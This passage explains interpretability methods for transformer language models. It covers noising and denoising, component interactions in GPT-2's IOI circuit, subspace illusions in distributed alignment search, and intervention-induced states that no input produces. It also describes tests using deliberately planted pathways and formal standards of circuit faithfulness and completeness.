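The interaction is zero if either contribution is the same on both prompts, or if k is zero and the score is a plain sum. Otherwise it grows with the difference in each contribution between the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that in real transformers the interaction is at most the product of the size of the component's change, the size of the bypass's change, and the greatest curvature of the later computation between the four runs. When they gradually moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly linearly, as the formula predicts when only Δm changes.

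The choice of prompts therefore affects how closely noising and denoising agree. The table gives the rank correlation between the two measures across all attention heads in GPT-2 small.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | The starting year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
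| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose an ending above 32. On this task and on IOI with unrelated names, agreement was even lower in larger models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report correlations as low as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on greater-than. These correlations may exaggerate the practical disagreement, because they cover every head and many heads have effects so close to zero that their order means little.

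Using nearly identical prompts makes the two measures agree, but it can also hide components. If the corrupted IOI sentence only swaps the names, all four induction heads rank outside the top 26 under noising. If it uses three unrelated names, the induction head L5H5 ranks second. The original and swapped sentences both contain a repeated name, so comparing them shows little about the heads that detect repetition.

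Compiled models can also make interactions look rarer than they are in trained models. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled with Tracr, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair tested. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so variables rarely interact unless the program combines them. A method that works on these models therefore hasn't been tested on the interactions found in trained ones.

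### The heads that each measure misses

When the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names, noising and denoising miss different parts of the IOI circuit. The ranks below are out of 144 heads, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Pure effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
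| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underrates heads whose work overlaps with that of other heads. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising. The error is more serious for L9H6, one of the three heads that normally copy the right name, which noising ranks as the third most harmful head in the model. When L9H6 is noised, the rest of the model more than makes up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda expected a main component to remain visible despite its backups, because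 backups usually restore only part of what was lost.

Denoising misses most of the heads that the name movers depend on. Noising puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising includes only L5H5. These heads help the model detect that "John" appears twice. In the corrupted sentence no name is repeated, so restoring one of these heads gives the rest of the circuit little usable information.

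In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal between whole groups of heads in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary noising, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. They then scored both groups again while holding some of the later components at their clean outputs, averaging over different choices of which to hold. This time the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The new ranking fits the circuit's known roles better, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a developer deleted the name movers, because the held components can't react as they would in the real model.

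The interaction is usually negative for heads that do overlapping work and positive for heads that depend on others, so its sign gives some idea of a head's role. But L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, even though L5H5 helps the answer and L10H7 opposes it. Ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 roughly halves both heads' noising effects, from 1.08 to 0.58 for L5H5 and from −1.25 to −0.62 for L10H7.

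A small interaction effect does not guarantee independence either. It is measured between a head and everything else at once, so opposite interactions with different groups can cancel, and it does not show how the head's effect changes when a particular group is ablated. The backup head L10H2 has an interaction of only −0.07, but its noising effect rises sixfold when the name movers are ablated.

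These figures are averages, and the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the average effect.

### Adding up the effects of several heads

Interactions cause a further problem when a researcher ablates several components together. For two components A and B:

joint effect = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + cross-interaction

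The cross-interaction is also the amount by which ablating B changes A's effect, and vice versa. Three components have a term for each pair and another for all three together. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the full sum has about 67 million cross-interaction terms, and a researcher cannot determine any of them from the 26 separate effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a striking example from GPT-2 small, again using replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names.

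| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Whether the heads outside the circuit help the model depends on whether the circuit is intact. While it is intact, they raise the logit difference by 1.44. Once it is ablated, they lower the logit difference by 1.08, pushing the model towards the wrong name. Ablating every head therefore does less damage than ablating only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects of the two groups simply added, ablating every head would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The cross-interaction makes the actual drop about 2.5 smaller.

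Cross-interactions can also make joint damage larger than expected, as Gong and colleagues found for the name movers and their backups. Backup heads do not explain every such case. In the greater-than circuit of GPT-2 small, mean-ablating MLP layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and mean-ablating MLP layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The circuit's early MLP layers were first described mostly as a chain. In a pure chain, ablating an early layer already removes part of the later layers' input, so the joint damage should be smaller than the sum. The larger damage suggests that the two layers also do overlapping work.

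### The combinations that single patches never reach

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching two heads separately, even with many different values, often fails to reveal how they interact. Suppose head A feeds a later head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Patching A also changes b, because B recomputes, while patching B leaves a at its clean value. Single patches therefore cover only two lines in the plane of possible combinations of a and b, however many values the researcher tries.

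Take a made-up case in which both clean outputs are 0 and B copies whatever A outputs, so b equals a unless the researcher patches B. Two theories of the model's score are:

theory 1: score = a + b

theory 2: score = a + b + a × (b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 2, and B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
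| Patch A to 2 and hold B at its clean output | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The extra term in theory 2 is zero whenever b equals a or a is 0, so it vanishes on both lines. Single patches therefore cannot distinguish the two theories, however many are run, but one experiment that controls both heads can.

Kadu and colleagues counted how much single patches can miss. They considered every theory in which the score is a cubic polynomial of the heads' outputs, and assumed that each connection is affine, meaning that a later output is a constant plus multiples of earlier ones. With two heads, a cubic has 10 coefficients, made up of one constant, two linear terms, three quadratic terms and four cubic terms. Patching one head varies the outputs along a line, where a cubic has only 4 coefficients. The two heads' lines share the clean point, so single patches give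 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent constraints and leave 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined.

With five heads there are 56 coefficients. The five lines supply 5 × 4 = 20 constraints, but 4 of these are duplicates at the clean point, so 16 remain. That leaves 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4%) unconstrained, compared with 30% for two heads. Single patches therefore rule out less about how heads combine as the number of heads in a circuit grows.

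The exact result holds only if the connection is affine. If the connection is a normalisation step, the simplest hidden polynomial has degree 5, and if it is a softmax or a gate of the kind Kadu and colleagues analysed, no polynomial is completely hidden. Real models also deviate from these idealised connections. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers. They summarised each layer's output by how far it favoured one answer over another. B's recomputed outputs scattered around the line, so single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic theories.

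In practice, single patches often gave weak evidence. In 171 of the 185 runs, the kind of term that separates the two theories above was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both layers together as when they patched one alone. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and it shows only how easily an interaction could be detected, not that these models contain one.

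### The transport contrast

Kadu and colleagues also propose a direct test of whether B's effect carries over, or "transports", when A changes. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to u and B's to v. The test compares the effect of changing B in two settings:

transport contrast = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean)] − [Y(clean, v) − Y(clean, clean)]

The right bracket is the ordinary effect of patching B, and the left bracket is the effect of the same patch after A has changed. If the two are equal, the contrast is zero and the measured effect still holds after the change to A. In the made-up case, changing B from 0 to 3 while A is clean adds 3 under both theories. With A at 2, the same change still adds 3 under theory 1 but adds 9 under theory 2, so the contrast under theory 2 is 6.

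Measuring head B's effect while head A is patched takes two runs, one with both heads patched and one with A patched and B held at its clean output. Single patching supplies neither, because B recomputes when only A is patched. A fitted formula was no substitute for these runs. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to their single patches on the IOI task, its typical error in predicting the contrast was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

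They ran the full test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with each of the four S-inhibition heads as A and each of the three name movers as B. After they excluded runs in which the logit difference barely varied, 31 combinations of head pair and prompt remained, each tested with 256 pairs of replacement outputs. In the median combination, the name mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over the 256 tests. The largest single shift in each combination had a median of 17.4% across the 31 combinations.

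A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight other sentence templates. In all eight, the typical shift was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. Both limits are fairly loose. The researchers chose them after the initial analysis, and 0.10 logits is more than ten times the median shift they had already seen. The full range is several times larger than the typical effect, so 1% of the range is about 6% of the typical effect.

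Kadu and colleagues also planned to compare these pairs with early heads that have no known role in the task. The comparison failed because most shifts for the early heads were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably. Shifts for the IOI heads were clearly above the noise in all 281 usable cases, so the interaction is real but small. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, they still describe the result as exploratory. They have not run the transport test in the larger Qwen models.

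### How both results can be true

The two studies report very different figures for the same circuit. L9H9's interaction effect is almost as large as its pure effect, while the name movers' effects barely shift in the transport test. The results differ partly because the studies change different amounts of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues change the whole prompt around L9H9, which alters the other name movers, the backups and the negative heads at once. Kadu and colleagues keep the clean prompt and change one S-inhibition head. The interaction depends on how far the bypass moves, so the smaller change should usually produce a smaller interaction.

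The percentages also have different baselines. The name movers' typical effect in the transport test was 0.322 logits, measured with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt. This is close to L9H9's noising effect of 0.294 and far below that head's pure effect of 2.575. The transport test therefore suggests that an effect already reduced by compensation stays about the same when one S-inhibition head changes, but it doesn't show that the compensation was small.

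Results for pairs of heads also differ depending on whether the later head can recompute its output. Suppose head A outputs 1, head B copies A, and the score is their sum, 2. Ablating A with zero makes B output 0 too, so the score falls by 2. Ablating B alone lowers the score by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The cross-interaction is 2 − (2 + 1) = −1, even though the score is a plain sum. If the researcher instead sets B's output directly, changing it from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 1 whether or not A is ablated, so the transport contrast is zero.

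The experiment that measured the cross-interaction between L8H6 and L5H5 let the later head recompute, so the measurement includes any change in what L8H6 writes once L5H5 is gone. The transport test deliberately excludes such changes. Most of the known effect of S-inhibition heads comes from changing where the name movers attend, and thus what they write. Kadu and colleagues forced the name movers' outputs, so they tested only how later parts of the model combine the two heads' contributions. Their result doesn't conflict with the evidence that name movers depend on S-inhibition heads.

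An auditor who plans to remove two components from a model should let everything else recompute during the test, because it will also recompute in the edited model. Forcing outputs is better for finding out whether an interaction arises inside the later component or in the layers after it. Either way, the auditor has to change both components in the same run. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, few enough to test them all, but it has 487,344 groups of three, including the name movers.

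## Can an intervention succeed through a mechanism the model never uses?

An intervention can succeed through a hidden pathway, a route through the model that natural inputs never activate. Suppose an auditor copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another, and the answer changes exactly as predicted. The copied values now sit beside values from a different prompt, and together they may form a state that no input would produce. If later layers responded to that state through a hidden pathway, the result shows what the model does when someone forces its state, but little about how it normally works, including whether it uses the copied part to produce the answer.

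### States that no input produces

Zero ablation and extreme doses can push a component outside its normal range, but an intervention can also combine normal values into an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example in which the natural states are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes always contains such combinations.

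In a second example from the same paper, such a state gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A small network takes four numbers, a to d, and adds up three hidden units. A positive score means "class A".

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The researcher tries to turn class B states into class A states by adding the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

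| State | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

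Both patches succeed. In case 1 the score comes entirely from unit 3, which never fires on natural states. In case 2 it comes from unit 1, which also fires on natural class A states. Someone who looked only at the scores would find case 1 more convincing.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole head or layer. This changes the activation only along that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. A common method for finding the direction, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains it so that patching along it makes the model answer as if one fact about the prompt had changed. The training objective depends only on the model's answer, so DAS can return any direction that produces that answer.

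Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that simply copies its input x to its output:

hidden values: h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

h1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. h2 is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on every input. Only h3 both varies with the input and affects the output. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5.

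| What the researcher patches | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both h1 and h2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction that combines h1 and h2 equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The patch in the last row works as well as patching h3, even though patching h1 and h2, separately or together, has no effect. Position along the combined direction depends on the sum h1 + h2, which is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other. The patch has to raise the sum by 4 without changing the difference h1 − h2, so it adds 2 to each. The change to h1 doesn't affect the output, so the output rises by 4 entirely because of the 2 added to h2.

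The difference between the prompts therefore comes from the ignored part of the direction, and the dormant part turns that difference into an effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is strongest when the two parts have equal weight, provided that one is perfectly ignored and the other perfectly dormant.

Many directions in an MLP layer's neuron activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity don't reach it.

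Makelov and colleagues returned to the IOI circuit to find a real case. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the order of the names, and the name movers, which read that signal, but the layer contributes little to the task. They trained one direction in that layer's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

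| What the researchers patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction learned in the residual stream works with or without its ignored part, and patching the whole state has a similar effect. ("Ignored" here means that the name movers' queries do not read it, since every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component.) The direction learned in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name.

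The learned directions also worked on names and sentence templates not used in the search, so the MLP result was not due to memorised examples. Makelov and colleagues then trained a direction in an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained layer did. The effect evidently depends on where the layer sits in the model and does not require the layer to have learned anything about names.

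Makelov et al. (2023) describe directions in activation space that combine two parts: one varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along such a direction uses the first part to activate the second. They expect to find these directions wherever an MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, they found MLP directions that changed a recalled fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's city from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the part that doesn't affect the output or patched the layer's whole activation. They also show that a direction like this corresponds to a small edit of the layer's weights. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer had stored the fact.

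### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, agree that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity also varies in ignored dimensions, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part and can fail a test that removes it.

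Their example is h3 in the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, even though h3 does carry the signal.

The copying network is too simple to show whether the test works. The remainder is a short vector, which shrinks the patch. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to unit length in their code, which raises the output to 5. But the illusory direction then passes the test too, because a network with a single output has only one direction that is not ignored.

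Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They got similar results in their replication (4% and 70%) and interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

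However, the model's average logit difference on IOI sentences starts at about 3.3. A 46.7% fall cuts the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. That is a large effect for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely changes the answer.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and many directions may be able to do that. A direction trained this way would probably not work for other facts.

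Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that MLP layer 8 could contain two real signals about name order that cancel each other, and that patching one direction would separate them. They consider this less likely, partly because the random layer gave the same result. They also concede that rotating the copying network's axes makes the illusory direction the natural one. In a real model, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with other components, which they think would make explanations worse.

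Whatever term an auditor uses, the direction in MLP layer 8 can influence the answer, but the layer as a whole does not pass on the name-order signal when the model runs normally.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Finding that patching a learned direction changes the answer more than patching the whole state is a warning sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if you split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts counteract it.

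In the copying network, patching along the equal combination of h1 and h2 changes the output by +4, patching along their difference changes it by −4, and patching h3 changes it by +4. These changes sum to exactly +4, the same as the effect of patching everything.

Such excesses are common in published results, and Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of them to how researchers train the direction. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on the last state before the output moved the verdict on a movie review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, changing only the training target, so that the direction had to match the effect of replacing the input, removed most of the excess at that last state.

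If patching a direction has more effect than patching the whole state, that alone does not prove that the direction relies on a hidden pathway. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream also has more effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and they have good evidence that the name movers read it. But the comparison is easy to run, because patching the whole state requires no training, and it gives an auditor a baseline for how much of the measured effect the model itself produces.

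Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers computed at a token position passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed this advice and chose its subspaces to be nearly independent of each other, without training them for their effect on the answer.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

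Grant and colleagues examined how often three common intervention methods leave the natural range in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between two average states, and in another test they replaced states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each state from a small number of learned features. They also repeated a published DAS experiment on a Llama-based model.

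Grant and colleagues compared the altered states from each method with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced states farther from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the original findings wrong.

They call divergence harmless if later layers ignore it or if it stays within a range that later layers treat the same way. For example, if a later layer responds only to whether a number is positive, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that affects the answer. Divergence can also prime the model to behave differently in another context. In an extended version of their four-number network, the patched state from case 1 gives class A until a context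 signal exceeds 0.75, when it switches to a third class. Natural states switch only above 1.25. An auditor who tested the patch only with weak signals would miss the change.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A developer who only wants a direction that reliably controls the model's answer may be able to accept a hidden pathway, but an auditor who wants to know how the model reaches its answers in normal use cannot.

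As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the properties the patch should produce. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In a small artificial task, directions trained on a version of this penalty alone also transferred better to classes left out of training.

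The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and may still leave a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues also suggest projecting a patched state back among the natural ones. In the four-number example, this turns off unit 3 and removes the false success in case 1. It also removes the success in case 2, where only a naturally active unit had fired, because the point halfway between the two natural class A states scores zero. A success that disappears after projection therefore did not necessarily depend on a hidden pathway.

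### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so researchers cannot check a method for detecting these interventions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this by adding pathways to Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

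Each pathway consists of 24 units that read the input to a later MLP layer. A unit fires only if its reading is slightly higher than its highest reading on any test prompt. The units therefore don't fire on any test prompt, and the models' answers stay the same. After an intervention, Liu and Chen can switch the units off and check whether the new answer remains. If it doesn't, they count the intervention as a wrong-mechanism success.

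They used four kinds of pathway, which differ in where the units send their output:

- straight to the scores of words in the vocabulary
- into one existing neuron
- across 64 existing neurons
- across 128 existing neurons, with each one held inside its natural range, so that only the combination is abnormal.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations of model, task and pathway. An obvious test for wrong-mechanism successes measures how far the altered state lies from natural ones. They evaluated this and other tests by AUROC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a random wrong-mechanism success than to a random genuine one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

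On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small, ordinary-looking change, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. On the verb task, the same measures scored no higher than 0.62.

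### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at later neurons instead. They first record each neuron's normal range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end. After an intervention, they rerun the model and clamp every later neuron to its range, one layer at a time. The test score is the share of a typical lead that disappears:

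score = (lead after the intervention − lead after clamping) / typical lead on natural prompts

Suppose an intervention gives the new answer a lead of 5 logits and clamping reduces that lead to 1. If the typical lead is 4, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. Changes that do not affect later neurons leave the score at zero, so the test does not flag this harmless divergence.

Clamping had an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model for the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen treat these scores as an upper bound because they designed the pathways to be visible to such a test. For the units that write straight to the vocabulary, clamping is almost the same operation as switching the pathway off.

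Pathways that keep every neuron in range are harder to detect. Liu and Chen tried a second version of the test that moves each layer's activity towards the combinations found in its 30 most similar natural states, then clamps it. The table gives AUROCs for in-range pathways only.

| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
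| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps considerably in the Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen, but no test they tried works reliably on gender in Qwen.

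### Learned directions find the pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on models that already contained planted pathways. The table covers the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range and shows how many of the resulting successes got more than half of their lead from a pathway.

| Model | Gender | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
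| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On gender, the search nearly always settled on the planted pathway, even though the model had a working mechanism of its own. On verbs, where the natural signal is strong, the search in GPT-2 small mostly did not use the planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier pathway exists.

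Interventions along directions that DAS had learned in the unmodified model could also succeed through a planted pathway. When Liu and Chen applied these directions at up to four times the strength of the normal patch, between 31% and 77% of the successes on gender came mainly from that pathway.

One experiment on GPT-2 small added a penalty for directions that push later layers away from natural activity. On gender, the penalty cut the share of successful interventions that relied on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when the search could not use the genuine signal. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but at least 92% of those that did still relied on such a pathway.

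### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

The planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often real models have such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the four models without planted units, and added the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted successful interventions that scored above 1, which means clamping removed more than a typical natural lead.

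For standard methods, including whole-state patching and ordinary DAS, such cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and there were almost none in Qwen2.5-7B. This is reassuring only for pathways that push single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of that kind but at most 2.6% of those that stayed in range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways through attention or other positions.

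They then used a restricted form of DAS, which cannot use the direction that ordinary DAS finds or the main directions in which natural states vary. If these directions contain all the genuine signal, any success must come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, the restricted search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples when they excluded only one main direction, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The most likely explanation is that some of the genuine signal lies outside the excluded directions.

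The results differed for Qwen2.5-7B. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes scored above 1 when one main direction was excluded, and 47 of 155 did when four were excluded, about 30% in each case. On the gender task, the shares were 12–14%, from much smaller samples. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20. Patching the whole state there produced no successes that scored above 1, and ordinary DAS produced 2 out of 808.

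The neurons involved are also active on natural prompts, but the interventions pushed them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen say only that these interventions may have succeeded through the wrong mechanism, because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off as a check. Clamping can also cause later layers to compensate, which makes the test overestimate how much an answer depends on the clamped neurons.

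## Does a circuit that works alone explain the whole model?

A circuit that still produces a behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated may not fully explain that behaviour. The intact model may also use other components, and a different circuit might have passed the same test.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit. Here, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is set to its mean. C∖K is the circuit after a researcher also ablates a set of components K.

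faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C

minimality: for every component v in C, some set K of the others makes |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| large

Faithfulness measures only whether the intact circuit behaves like the whole model. A circuit is complete if the two still behave alike after the same components are removed from both. It is minimal if removing any one of its components changes its behavior, even if the change appears only when certain other components are also missing.

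Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that contains two identical chains of components, C1 and C2, either of which can supply the answer. The score is 1 if at least one chain works and 0 otherwise. Another component, N, never affects the answer.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Lowest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
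| C1, C2 and N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but C1 alone is incomplete. Ablating all of C1 removes that entire circuit, yet the model still answers through C2.

The IOI backups create the same problem in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, perhaps because the effects of the two omitted groups partly cancel. The simpler circuit is more faithful but explains the model less well, because when the three name movers are ablated, the full model still copies the right name through its backups and the simpler circuit has no heads left to do it.

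The 26-head circuit includes the known backups but is still incomplete. It has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Ablating random subsets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. When they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, the gap reached 3.09 logits, compared with the intact model's total of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and most had no obvious interpretation.

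Every head passed the minimality test, but to pass, a head only had to change the logit difference by 1% of its original value for some choice of K.

### Which published circuits pass formal tests?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar standards into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The tolerance allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
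- Independence: after the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any one connection should change the circuit's score more than removing a useless connection does. To get useless connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

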